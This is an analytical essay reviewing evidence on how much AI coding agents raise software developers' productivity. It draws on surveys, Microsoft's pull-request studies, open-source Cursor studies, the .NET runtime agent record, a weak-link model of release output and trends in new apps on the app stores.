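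Such losses can greatly distort a developer's estimate of the gain. Suppose a fix would take her 60 minutes by hand. The agent takes 5 minutes, she returns 15 minutes after it finishes, and she spends 20 minutes reviewing the result. The fix took 40 minutes, which is 1.5 times as fast as working by hand, but she may remember it as taking 5 minutes, which would be 12 times as fast. If she did useful work while the agent ran, the true gain was larger than 1.5 times.

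Some of the work of checking AI output falls on colleagues, and developers can't report time they don't know about. According to InfoQ, engineering leaders in Atlassian's 2026 survey reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. Individual developers could therefore report large savings even if part of the work had only moved to someone else.

The answer options in a survey also affect its results. The lowest band in Atlassian's 2025 results was "less than 4 hours" saved, so respondents had no way to report that AI had lost them time. Wittig and Mailach warn more generally that positively worded questions can turn bad outcomes into neutral disagreement.

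#### Answering about value

METR thinks people commonly answer in terms of speed unless a survey steers them away from it. Its own results support this, since the median gain was higher for speed than for value, though METR had expected an even wider gap. For example, if someone spends a tenth of her week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, that alone makes her 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as fast, even if the website had little value.

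Developers' satisfaction with a tool also doesn't always match the time they say it saves them. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of 2,898 engineers who used GitHub Copilot were satisfied or very satisfied with it, yet around 60% reported saving less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied while saving only 30 minutes a week, and over 100 others were neutral or dissatisfied despite saving more than two hours a week. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that surveys generally find developers who accept more AI suggestions feel more productive, but that their reports don't necessarily match what they ship.

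METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the tools' value, which they may judge more objectively than developers do. This could help, since a manager can see whether anyone uses a new dashboard. But managers can be too optimistic as well. In 2025, Atlassian's managers reported time savings as large as their developers did. Atlassian took this as a sign that the two groups understood each other, but they may have shared inflated expectations.

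### Why surveys are still worth running

Surveys cover work that trials have trouble measuring, because a developer who runs four agents at once, or who refuses to do a 20-hour task by hand, can still describe what has changed. METR had to ask developers in its second trial to learn that they were holding back tasks. Surveys are also easy to run inside AI companies.

Surveys and trials also leave out different people, since the few who answer a survey may mostly be those with strong views about AI. It is therefore useful to consider both, though the truth doesn't necessarily lie halfway between their results. The recent surveys also cover newer tools than most of the experiments do, so part of the difference may be due to real progress.

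For now, the survey answers are good evidence that many developers gain something from agents, but weak evidence of how much. METR's value figures are more believable than its speed figure because they measure the right thing and cover the whole month. Given who responded and how well the largest claims held up, a typical developer's gain in value is probably below 2x.

METR wants to improve future surveys by questioning the same people again and comparing their forecast of 2.5 times for 2027 with what they report that year. It also suggests taking away some respondents' AI tools for a month, which would make them think harder about what the tools are worth.

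Another approach is to check employees' answers against other records from the same company. METR did this at Anthropic over 11 weeks in 2026, combining staff surveys with about 15 interviews and internal data on models, computing power and staffing (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

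## Whether developers merge more code after adopting agents

A count of merged pull requests doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and it covers ordinary work, including that of developers who would refuse to join a trial. But researchers still have to estimate how much developers would have merged without the agent.

The most detailed study comes from Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, by Emerson Murphy-Hill, Jenna Butler and Alexandra Savelieva, follows tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to April 2026. The engineers could use two terminal-based agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The researchers estimate that early adopters merged 24% more pull requests than they would have without the agents.

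These engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, with autocomplete, chat and an agent mode. The 24% is therefore the gain from adding a command-line agent to those tools, and the gain from AI as a whole could be larger.

### Who adopted

Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied adoption among engineers who could use Copilot CLI but had never had a Claude Code license, because only certain divisions and individuals had been given Claude Code. They looked at who tried Copilot CLI and who kept using it, which they defined as using it on at least 5 of the first 14 days.

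Colleagues' use was the best predictor of who tried Copilot CLI. When more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used it in the past two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher than when none had. An engineer who would otherwise have a 2% chance of trying it in a given week would have about a 6% chance. The odds were also 82% higher if the engineer's own manager used it. Some of this may be because people who work together do similar work and find the same tool useful at the same time, rather than because they influence each other.

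Engineers who created at least two pull requests per week before the rollout had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who created none, and 31% higher odds of staying with it. Regular users of Copilot in the editor were more likely to try the new tool but less likely to keep it, perhaps because they could go back to a familiar tool. Years at the company made little difference.

The adopters were already merging more code than their colleagues before they started using the agent, so a simple comparison of the two groups would overstate the agent's effect.

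### How the researchers built the comparison

To avoid this, they predicted the adopters' output from that of engineers who never used either tool:

1. They selected engineers who used Claude Code or Copilot CLI between 5 and 11 January 2026 and had recently merged at least two pull requests.
2. They took a sample of engineers who created pull requests but never used either agent, and split them at random into ten groups. For each group they calculated the average number of merged pull requests per engineer per day.
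3. They fitted a model of how the adopters' daily average had moved with those ten averages over the previous 461 days.
4. They used the ten averages after 5 January to predict what the adopters would have merged over the next 115 days, and compared that with what they did merge.

If adopters merged 1.2 times as many pull requests as other developers before adopting agents, and the others later average 0.5 a day, the model predicts that the adopters would average 0.6 without agents. An actual average of 0.744 would then be a gain of 24%. This comparison accounts for the adopters' earlier lead, as well as for holidays and company-wide deadlines.

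The estimated gain was 24.0%, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The estimate fell from 29.4% for February to 20.0% for March and April, but the two intervals overlap so much that the drop could easily be chance. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a slow decline.

As a placebo test, the researchers reran the analysis as though the tools had arrived on 6 October 2025, before they actually did. If the adopters had already been pulling ahead of their colleagues, the test would have shown a gain. The estimated change was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%, all of it far below 24%.

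The test can't rule out another cause that began in January, such as a big project that led engineers to try an agent. The comparison group, whose members opened neither tool in the four months through the end of April, could also distort the result. If some of them had moved to work that involves less coding, their falling output would lower the prediction and make the adopters' gain look too large.

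However, the study counts anyone who opened a tool even once in that first week as an adopter for the whole period, which dilutes the measured effect of regular use.

### Heavy weeks and light weeks

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's output across different weeks. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. Differences between engineers in skill, seniority and choice of team can't explain these increases, because each comparison involves the same person.

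Developers may merge more code in weeks when they use an agent more, even if the agent has no effect, because both depend on how much time they spend coding. Suppose an engineer opens the agent whenever she codes, and merges one pull request per day of coding with or without it. In a week with no meetings, she uses the agent on five days and merges five pull requests. If meetings take up three days, she uses it on two days and merges two.

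Easier work would also produce this pattern. A week of small bug fixes suits an agent and yields many pull requests, while a week spent on one difficult design might involve little agent use and yield none. The researchers therefore report an association and don't claim that the agent caused the whole difference.

#### Holding the hours constant

Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, tried to separate the tool's effect from that of busy weeks. They studied 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025, using logs of how long each engineer spent in code editors and web browsers. The tool was Copilot inside the editor, so this isn't a second test of the command-line agents. In simplified form, their model was:

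log(expected pull requests) = a + w + 0.021·C + 0.031·B + u

Here a is a constant for each engineer, w is a constant for each week, C and B are hours in the code editor and the browser, and u depends on how much the engineer used Copilot that week. In this equation, ten extra hours in the editor go with about 23% more pull requests. This suggests roughly how much busy weeks alone could add to the figures for the command-line agents, which are not corrected for these hours.

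With hours held constant, engineers still completed more pull requests when they used Copilot more:

| Copilot interactions in the week | Pull requests compared with a week of no use |
|---|---|
| 1–41 | 21% more |
| 42–164 | 39% more |
| 165 or more | 41% more |

Heilman and colleagues ran seven checks on this result. Several of them make simple explanations unlikely:

- Using Microsoft's AI features in Word, Teams and other office programs went with at most about 3% more pull requests, so general enthusiasm for AI that week doesn't explain the gain.
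- An engineer's use of Copilot barely predicted how many pull requests her teammates completed, which counts against shared deadlines as the cause.
- The gain was largest for pull requests that touched seven or more files, at 70% in the heaviest weeks. Splitting the same work into smaller pieces would have produced the opposite pattern.
- Leaving out changes that touched only documentation or settings made the gain larger.

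Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' pull requests in weeks of heavy Copilot use. Heilman and colleagues take this as evidence that they weren't writing more code at the expense of reviewing. But Copilot's suggestions in the editor should help much less with reviewing code than with writing it, so a rise in both suggests that engineers were more productive in general in those weeks, and Copilot may not account for all of the extra code.

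The logs also don't record how hard the work was. An engineer can spend 30 hours in her editor on a single bug or on routine features. If she uses Copilot less while working on the bug, the model attributes the whole difference in output to Copilot. Almost all of the measured gain is between no use and moderate use, and a regular user's weeks without Copilot may well be unusual.

The estimates of 40% to 50% all come from comparing weeks of heavy use with weeks of no use. The comparison with non-adopters gave 24%, and the randomized experiment at Microsoft in 2022 and 2023 gave 27% for people who used an older version of Copilot. For a typical adopter, an estimate between 20% and 30% is more plausible.

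#### A larger gain for Microsoft's own tool

Among engineers who used only one of the two command-line agents, Copilot CLI users merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agent, and Claude Code users merged 11.4% more. The difference between these gains is too large to plausibly be due to chance in a sample of this size.

The researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They call the result surprising because developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code at the time. They suggest that engineers used the tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI fits better with how Microsoft works.

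The gap could also come from how the comparison was made. It counts any week in which a developer used the tool, so one day with Claude Code counts the same as five with Copilot CLI. If Copilot CLI users opened their tool on more days, that could produce much of the gap. The researchers also counted only pull requests on Azure DevOps, one of Microsoft's code-hosting services, so they would miss more of the output of whichever group worked more on GitHub. And since Claude Code went to selected divisions, the two groups were probably building different things.

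The underlying models may not have differed much. GitHub Copilot can run Anthropic's Claude models, and the researchers mostly used those when Copilot helped them draft the paper. The gap may still be real, but it's a poor basis for choosing between the tools.

### Evidence from outside Microsoft

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied 1,000 organizations that used Cursor, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*. In Plushcap's summary of the study, organizations merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor's agent arrived.

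Counting merges by organization has the advantage of including any output that an adopter's colleagues lose. If an engineer merges more because a colleague has stopped coding to review the engineer's work, the organization's total correctly stays flat. In the Microsoft comparison, that colleague might be in the group that never used an agent, and the colleague's lost output would then make the adopter's gain look larger than it was. But an organization's total also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as hiring.

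In Sarkar's data, more experienced developers accepted more of the agent's code. LeadDev reports that they were also more likely to ask it for plans and explanations, although nearly two thirds of all first messages were requests for code. At Microsoft, by contrast, junior engineers had a larger percentage gain in merged pull requests than mid-level ones. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because developers who accept more of an agent's code may also have produced more to begin with.

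Cursor later worked with Sarkar on a study of 500 companies. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi summarizes the study's finding as better AI leading to greater demand for AI. This is evidence that developers find the newer models useful, but it doesn't measure the work they finish.

#### Cursor in open-source projects

The gains disappeared quickly in one of the largest studies of open-source projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor settings file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not.

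In the first month after adoption, commits rose by 55% and projects added several times as many lines of code as expected. In the second month, the increase in commits fell to 14.5%. After that, neither measure showed a significant gain. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, commits were up by 2.6%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The effects on quality lasted. Automated warnings about possible faults in the code rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%. Much of the increase came from having more code to check. But even after adjusting for project size, code was about 9% more complex than it would have been without Cursor.

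He et al. find that more complex projects add less code later, but the effect is too small to explain why the gain from Cursor faded so quickly. They estimate that complexity would have had to grow by about 300%, or warnings by about 500%, to cancel that gain.

They think it more likely that many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, ran into its limits and stopped using it. The gain persisted in months when somebody edited the Cursor settings file, but such an edit also shows that somebody was working on the project that month, so this support is weaker than it looks.

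#### Projects with and without earlier AI tools

Agarwal and colleagues used nearly the same method to study projects that began receiving pull requests from agents, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025. They separated projects that already had an AI code editor from those with no sign of one.

In the 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, commits rose by 36% on average and lines added by 77%. In the 117 projects with an earlier AI editor, commits rose by 3% and lines added fell by 6%, but both changes could be due to chance. Complexity rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second.

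Agarwal and colleagues conclude that agents add little speed where a team already uses AI. They base this on a small sample, with only 73 comparison projects, and the margin of error allows for anything from a 14% fall in commits to a 23% rise. Complexity in the projects that adopted agents was already higher than expected two months before the first agent's pull request, which suggests that the comparison projects weren't a perfect match.

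### Why gains fade in one dataset and last in another

| Dataset | Soon after adoption | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft engineers with command-line agents, 2026 | Merged pull requests up 29% in February | Up 20% in March and April |
| Open-source projects with Cursor, 2024–25 | Commits up 55% in the first month | No significant gain after two months |
| Open-source projects whose first AI tool was an agent, 2025 | Commits up 111% in the first month | Lines added still up by 49% or more through month six |
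| Open-source projects with an earlier AI editor, 2025 | Commits up 16% to 28% in the first three months | Commits down 35% by month six |

Better tools probably explain much of the difference between the Cursor and Microsoft results. Many of the Cursor projects adopted the tool before its agent became the default way of working, while the Microsoft engineers used agents from 2026. Murphy-Hill and colleagues offer this as one reason their result differed. But better tools can't explain why the two groups in the 2025 data diverged, since both had access to the same agents.

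Earlier use of AI can't be the whole explanation either. Microsoft's engineers had used Copilot for years and still gained 24% from adding a command-line agent. They should have gained much less if an AI editor already provided most of the benefit.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also suggest that a project's average falls as an agent spreads from keen early users to less interested ones. That could happen in a large project, but the median project in the Cursor study had three contributors, which left few people for the agent to spread to.

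Continued use seems more important. A volunteer who gets frustrated with an agent can stop using it the same day. Microsoft encouraged its engineers to use AI and paid for the tools, and new users had colleagues who could help. Agarwal and colleagues counted only projects with at least ten pull requests from agents, which excluded those that tried an agent once and gave up. A lasting gain is therefore more likely in their data than in the Cursor study, where a single settings file was enough for a project to be included.

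The studies also use different measures, including lines of code and pull requests. A developer with a new agent might spend a weekend generating tests and documentation for a whole project, adding many lines at once and then none. At a company where colleagues review each change, the same work would appear as fewer pull requests, spread over a longer time. Part of the early spike in open source may therefore be a one-time cleanup.

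Four months is too short to tell whether harder-to-read code will eventually slow Microsoft's engineers. The researchers didn't measure code complexity, but the open-source results are a reason to do so.

### The .NET runtime, one pull request at a time

Microsoft's .NET team has published a detailed record of using GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which works asynchronously, on the .NET runtime, the software that runs programs written in C# and related languages. The runtime's repository has about 14 million lines, and a mistake in it can affect millions of developers.

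Between May 2025 and March 2026, maintainers asked the agent for 878 pull requests. They merged 535 and closed 253, and the other 90 were still open. The merge rate among those with a decision was 68%, compared with 87% for pull requests from Microsoft's own developers.

The agent did badly at first. A firewall stopped it from downloading what it needed to build the code, and nobody had written it any instructions, so it proposed fixes it couldn't test. The merge rate was 38% before the team's first repairs to this setup and 69% afterwards. The 38% figure comes from only a couple of dozen pull requests, and the models also improved over those months. Still, the setup probably contributed to the poor results, since a human developer who couldn't compile the code would have done badly too.

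Merge rates also varied by type of task. Maintainers merged 85% of the agent's cleanup work (such as removing obsolete code), 69% of its bug fixes, and 55% of its attempts to make the code faster.

In 52% of the agent's merged pull requests, a person had added commits of their own, compared with 10% for pull requests that people had started. The agent's merged pull requests also had more comments, with a median of 10 compared with 7. However, maintainers later reversed 3 of the 535, about the same rate as for other merged changes.

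#### Did the project merge more?

Stephen Toub, the engineer who wrote the account, submitted about 16 pull requests a month from May to September 2025 and about 35 a month over the next six months, counting the agent's as his own. On a flight in January, he started nine pull requests from his phone, seven of which were later merged. He estimated that the nine required five to nine hours of review from his colleagues.

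Toub was one of the two heaviest users, so his experience is weak evidence about a typical engineer. Across the whole project, maintainers merged 535 pull requests from the agent and 4,251 others in the same period. If nobody would otherwise have done any of the agent's work, it directly raised the total by about 13%, which is the most it could have added. If people would have done all of it anyway, the only gain was the time saved.

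The agent's pull requests presumably include both additional work and work that people would have done anyway. Of those linked to a recorded issue, 20% dealt with issues more than two years old, which people had agreed to fix but never got around to. These are probably real additions. Another 39% dealt with issues less than a day old, including newly reported bugs that someone might have fixed soon anyway.

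### What merge rates say about the agents

Merge rates differ widely between tools. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, collected agents' pull requests from 489 popular Python projects up to November 2025:

| Agent | Closed pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69% |
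| Cursor | 541 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% |

A tool's merge rate depends on when it opens the pull request as well as on the quality of its code. In the .NET project, Copilot's agent opened each pull request before writing any code, so abandoned tasks counted as failures, including 56 pull requests that contained no changes. If a tool lets the developer look at the result first and open a pull request only if she likes it, the same code will have a higher merge rate.

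The merge rate also depends on how much time maintainers have. Of the 253 pull requests that the .NET project closed, 44% were drafts that expired after 30 days because nobody had dealt with them, and only 16% took a wrong approach. A language model classified the pull requests, so both figures are approximate.

Developers can merge more pull requests even when the merge rate is lower. Cursor reports that in June 2026, longer conversations with its cloud agents were more likely to produce a pull request, but the share of pull requests that developers merged fell with conversation length, from 67% to 59%. The extra pull requests more than offset this fall, so longer conversations led to merged code more often.

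### What a merged pull request does not measure

Some useful work never gets merged, so a count of merged pull requests misses it. Toub asked the agent to make .NET reject certain odd search patterns that it had always accepted. The agent did so, but it had to change several existing tests, and those tests showed that the old behavior was deliberate. Toub closed the pull request and the issue, and estimated that finding this out himself would have taken several hours.

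Merged work can also be incomplete. A colleague reported that .NET mishandled a particular case when decoding text, and the agent fixed only that case. After the maintainers merged the fix, the colleague noticed other versions of the same problem and opened another pull request to fix them. A more curious developer might have fixed them all in one pull request, which would have been better work but would have lowered the count.

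Tests raise a similar problem. They made up 66% of the lines in the agent's merged .NET changes, compared with 50% in a sample of changes by people. The agent sometimes wrote tests that pass only if an existing bug is present. These tests will fail when someone fixes the bug, making the correct fix look like a mistake.

Little evidence suggests that individual changes by agents are buggier than those by people. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people and found that the agents' pull requests were about as likely to introduce bugs, or slightly less likely. This is compatible with the rising complexity found in the open-source studies, because code can work correctly and still be hard to change.

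The count also excludes costs. The .NET team didn't include the cost of running the agent or the automated tests on the agent's failed attempts, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues leave open whether 24% more pull requests justifies the expense.

A merged change also has to be released before it reaches most users. The .NET project has one major release a year and smaller updates every month, so a new feature that the agent finishes in an afternoon may wait many months before most developers can use it.

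## How much of the extra code becomes released and used software

Demirer and colleagues conducted the broadest study of how much extra code reaches users, following more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They estimated how much each measure of output, from lines of code to releases, rose after developers adopted autocomplete in 2022 or agents in 2025.

### From lines of code to releases

The table shows the estimated changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, compared with similar developers a year earlier. Demirer and colleagues prefer these weeks because people experiment with a new tool at first. For example, developers made 259% more commits than expected in the week they adopted a synchronous agent.

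| Weekly count | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | 30% |

The study's headline figures add together the separate effects of three generations of coding tools. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once synchronous agents are included and 180% with all three generations. The combined increase is smaller for projects, at about 50%, and for releases, at about 30%. The study did not follow one group of developers through all three generations, so the 180% describes a hypothetical developer who gets the average benefit of each.

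There is no separate release figure for asynchronous agents because they can't publish releases, although a person can release code the agents wrote. The 20% figure for synchronous agents includes such releases, since nearly three quarters of the developers it is based on had adopted an asynchronous agent.

That 20% is also an average of very different results. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users and 38% among users of Copilot's asynchronous agent, but were roughly unchanged among Codex users. Yet the number of pull requests that users opened themselves rose by similar amounts among Codex users (62%) and Copilot agent users (67%). The two tools do much the same job, so the gap in releases probably has more to do with who adopted them and what those users were building.

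The large percentage increases come mostly from people who had previously done little. Demirer and colleagues split the adopters of agents into tenths by their earlier activity. Commits rose by 1,285% in the least active tenth and by 12% in the most active tenth, which showed no gain in releases.

#### What counts as a release

The release count is less direct than it sounds. For each developer and week, the researchers listed every project the developer had worked on in the past twelve weeks and counted how many of them published a release that week. Besides hiding any growth in what each release contains, this has two odd consequences:

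- A developer who starts contributing to a second active project gets credit for its releases, even if it releases no more often than before. Agent users worked on 26% more projects, so this could account for some of their 20%.
- The estimate leaves out anyone whose projects had released nothing in the eleven weeks before adoption, because a percentage change from zero has no meaning. Somebody who publishes her first program with an agent's help therefore doesn't count.

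Counting the extra projects makes the gain in released software look too large, while leaving out first-time releases makes it look too small. It's hard to tell which error is larger.

### How well the estimates hold up

The main worry is that people adopt a tool at the start of a busy period. Demirer and colleagues ran several checks for this, and the checks support the estimates for commits much better than the estimate for releases.

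The adopters and their matches had moved in parallel for eleven weeks before adoption. The gains also lasted, and in one group they grew after a better model came out. Among people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits had leveled off by the autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. A busy spell that began in the spring wouldn't produce that pattern. Early adopters of autocomplete had no such rise in 2022, when the model behind it didn't change.

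Demirer and colleagues also say their autocomplete result is consistent with the randomized experiments by Cui and colleagues, but they compare a 36% rise in commits in their own study with a 26% rise in pull requests in the experiments. Their own estimate for pull requests is 11%. The margins of error are wide enough for both pull request estimates to be right, so the consistency is weaker evidence than it appears.

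The most informative check uses two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages a program with everything it needs to run). Docker adopters made 23% more commits in weeks 21 to 30. Even if busy spells caused that whole increase, and the same bias inflated the estimate for synchronous agents, the gain in commits from those agents would still be about 86%.

The same subtraction leaves a much smaller increase for releases. Adopters of synchronous agents had 20% more releases, compared with 12% for Docker adopters, and the 8-point difference could easily be due to chance. Docker may itself help people ship software, in which case subtracting its whole effect understates the effect of agents. Still, the evidence that agents increase releases is much weaker than the evidence that they increase commits.

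Docker adopters also changed 183% more lines of code but opened only 22% more pull requests, so their gain shrank closer to release, much as it did with autocomplete. Perhaps Docker speeds up coding, and the same limits then apply at later stages. But a busy month could also produce this pattern without any tool, since people can write a lot of code without publishing anything.

Wordy AI code would inflate the counts of lines and files, so the fall from 741% to 20% probably exaggerates the loss. Commits are a fairer starting point, and the fall from 109% to 20% is still steep. Agents don't seem to have led people to split their work into smaller commits, because the average commit didn't get shorter.

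#### Public code only

The study covers only public repositories. In internal GitHub data for November 2025, only 24% of the people who used asynchronous agents could be identified from public activity, and the rest used them only in private repositories. Those who could be identified did 73% of their agent work in public repositories.

Demirer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that they see most of what their adopters do. That seems right for those developers, but it is weak evidence about the other three quarters, many of whom presumably write software for an employer. The study also relies on confidential Microsoft data, and at least one author disclosed potentially relevant relationships, according to the paper's National Bureau of Economic Research edition.

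### The weak-link model

To explain why gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues treat software production as a chain of six stages: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage after the first combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as checking the code or deciding what belongs in a release. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while the effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

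G = (θ·A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight θ, between 0 and 1, describes how much the stage depends on the previous stage's output rather than on new effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one can replace the other. If σ is near zero, extra output from the previous stage is of little use without more effort, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without more wheels. If σ is above 1, a large enough supply of code can make up for scarce human effort.

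The study's estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose the team behind a budgeting app doubles the code it writes, and its next step depends equally on code and on people's work, so θ is one half. Then

G = (0.5 × 2⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21,

and output rises by about 21%. If the amount of code grows without limit, the first term disappears and

G = 0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26.

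Unlimited code would raise output by only 26%, and doubling the code would achieve most of that gain. Economists call this a weak-link model because once one input is plentiful, the scarce one limits output.

#### Amdahl's law

A simpler rule from computer engineering leads to a similar conclusion. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, states that speeding up one part of a job can't save more than that part's share of the time. If a part takes up a share p of the time and becomes k times as fast, the whole job becomes

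1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. For a developer who codes for 12 hours of a 40-hour week, p is 0.3, and tripling her coding speed gives the 1.25-fold gain calculated earlier. Even if the coding took no time at all, she would still have 28 hours of other work, so she could go at most 1.43 times as fast.

Here are the two rules side by side when coding accounts for half of the job:

| Increase in code or coding speed | Extra output, weak-link model | Extra output, Amdahl's law |
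|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 21% | 33% |
| 10 times | 26% | 82% |
| Unlimited | 26% | 100% |

The weak-link formula becomes Amdahl's law when σ is 0.5, but their assumptions differ. Under Amdahl's law, the developer can spend the hours she saves on the rest of the job. The weak-link calculation holds effort at later stages fixed. Demirer and colleagues call this a significant simplification, since in practice people will move some of their time between stages. A team that moves people from coding to testing might do better than the 26% ceiling.

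#### Does the model fit?

The researchers estimated θ and σ from the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. The best fit had σ at 0.25 and θ at 0.75, rather than the one half used above. For a 228% increase in lines, the fitted formula gives increases of 54% in files (51% measured), 30% in commits (36% measured), 19% in pull requests (11% measured), 13% in projects (14% measured) and 9% in releases (10% measured).

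The formula is a decent fit, though two adjustable numbers can fairly easily be made to follow five falling percentages. It also implies that unlimited code, passed through all five later stages, would raise releases by only about 9%. If the formula is right, autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the gains possible from faster code-writing alone, and any further gain has to come from help at later stages.

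Agents seem to provide some of that help. If synchronous agents only produced 741% more lines, the formula would predict 32% more commits and 9% more releases. The measured gains were 109% in commits and 20% in releases. But if we start from the measured 65% rise in pull requests and apply the formula to only the last two stages, it predicts 21% more releases, very close to the measured 20%. The researchers hadn't fitted the formula to agents, so this is modest evidence in its favor.

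A good fit doesn't show that human effort limits releases. A fixed release schedule would also keep the count flat, and would appear in the formula as a bottleneck. The estimate of 0.25 also comes from autocomplete, whose results look much like Docker's. It is best read as a summary of how gains shrank in this data, and 26% should not be treated as a law of software development.

### More new apps, but no more use of them

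If developers release more software, some of it should appear in app stores. Demirer and colleagues tracked new software in four app stores up to May 2026. They used repeated snapshots of each catalog because a single recent snapshot would miss apps that had been removed. They also excluded large platform owners such as Apple and Google, whose apps often come preinstalled.

| Marketplace | New software per month before agents | By spring or mid-2026 |
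|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025, after years of decline) | About 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 |
| SourceForge (mostly desktop software) | A few hundred | No acceleration |

Growth on the App Store matches the spread of coding agents most closely in time. Growth in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before agents were common, although autocomplete and chat assistants may have been enough for something as small as a browser extension. Public activity on GitHub also departed from its earlier trend around the start of 2025, and merged pull requests accelerated more than new repositories did.

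Other counts of iPhone apps agree fairly well. According to MacStories' *App Store Chaos*, the app analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that the number of new apps grew by 30% in 2025 to about 600,000. The rate then doubled in the first half of 2026, with about 560,000 new apps in those six months. MacStories warns that Sensor Tower extrapolates from incomplete data, but Appfigures, a rival firm, reports a similar rise in *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025), from 448,000 new apps in 2024 to 557,000 in 2025.

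Agents may not explain all of the increase. Appfigures also points to app makers who had learned to find users through TikTok and Instagram, which makes building a new app more attractive. *The Vibe Coding Effect* (Tilley, 2026) cites Sensor Tower data in which yearly App Store launches fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024. This implies that the 2025 total was still well below that of 2016, before coding agents were available.

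The number of new apps grew, but their total use didn't. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. On the App Store and Google Play, the totals were about the same in 2025 as in 2024. On Chrome they fell, continuing a decline that began before agents arrived. Downloads across the whole App Store rose by only 2% in the first half of 2026, according to Mendes's *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (2026).

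A growing share of new apps and browser extensions also attracts almost no users. The share of new App Store apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

#### Poor apps or slow discovery?

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the additional apps aren't very good. Making an app that people want takes more than writing code, because somebody still has to test it, polish it and change it in response to users. The other is that people have limited attention and take time to find new apps, so even good ones can go unnoticed when thousands launch every day. The data can't separate the two explanations.

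The first explanation probably accounts for much of the pattern, because it follows from faster coding. When an app took six months to build, people mostly built those they expected to do well. Now that it can take a few weeks, they also build apps they expect few people to use. The average new app then attracts fewer users, even if nobody has become worse at making them.

One example is InfoDrizzle, a news app described in The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026). Marco Pérez, a software engineer who had never made a mobile app, spent five weeks building a prototype with AI tools and two more preparing it for the App Store. It has earned about $500 in profit from 1,300 downloads, or roughly $70 per week of work, which would be low pay for an engineer. Download figures don't measure the app's value to Pérez himself, who had long wanted to read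 all his news in one place.

If good apps released in 2025 are just slow to be discovered, they should keep gaining users in their second year, whereas poor apps should not. The study's three-month window is too short to test this. Total downloads had barely grown by mid-2026, when apps launched in early 2025 had been available for more than a year. This is only weak evidence against slow discovery, because a few very popular apps could dominate the total and people may replace old apps with new ones.

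The researchers also argue that the new apps have not benefited users in any of the main ways they considered, including better matches between people and niche apps. They base this on the rising share of apps without an audience. But that share can rise even as more apps find an audience. On the App Store, the share of new apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. The number that reached ten ratings would have stayed the same if monthly launches grew by half over the same period, and risen if they grew by more.

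Ratings are also a crude measure of use, because many people never leave one. An app with 1,300 downloads would count as having failed to find an audience if fewer than 10 users rated it. The data show that the large increase in new apps did not bring a surge in new demand, but the apps may still have been useful to the people who used them.

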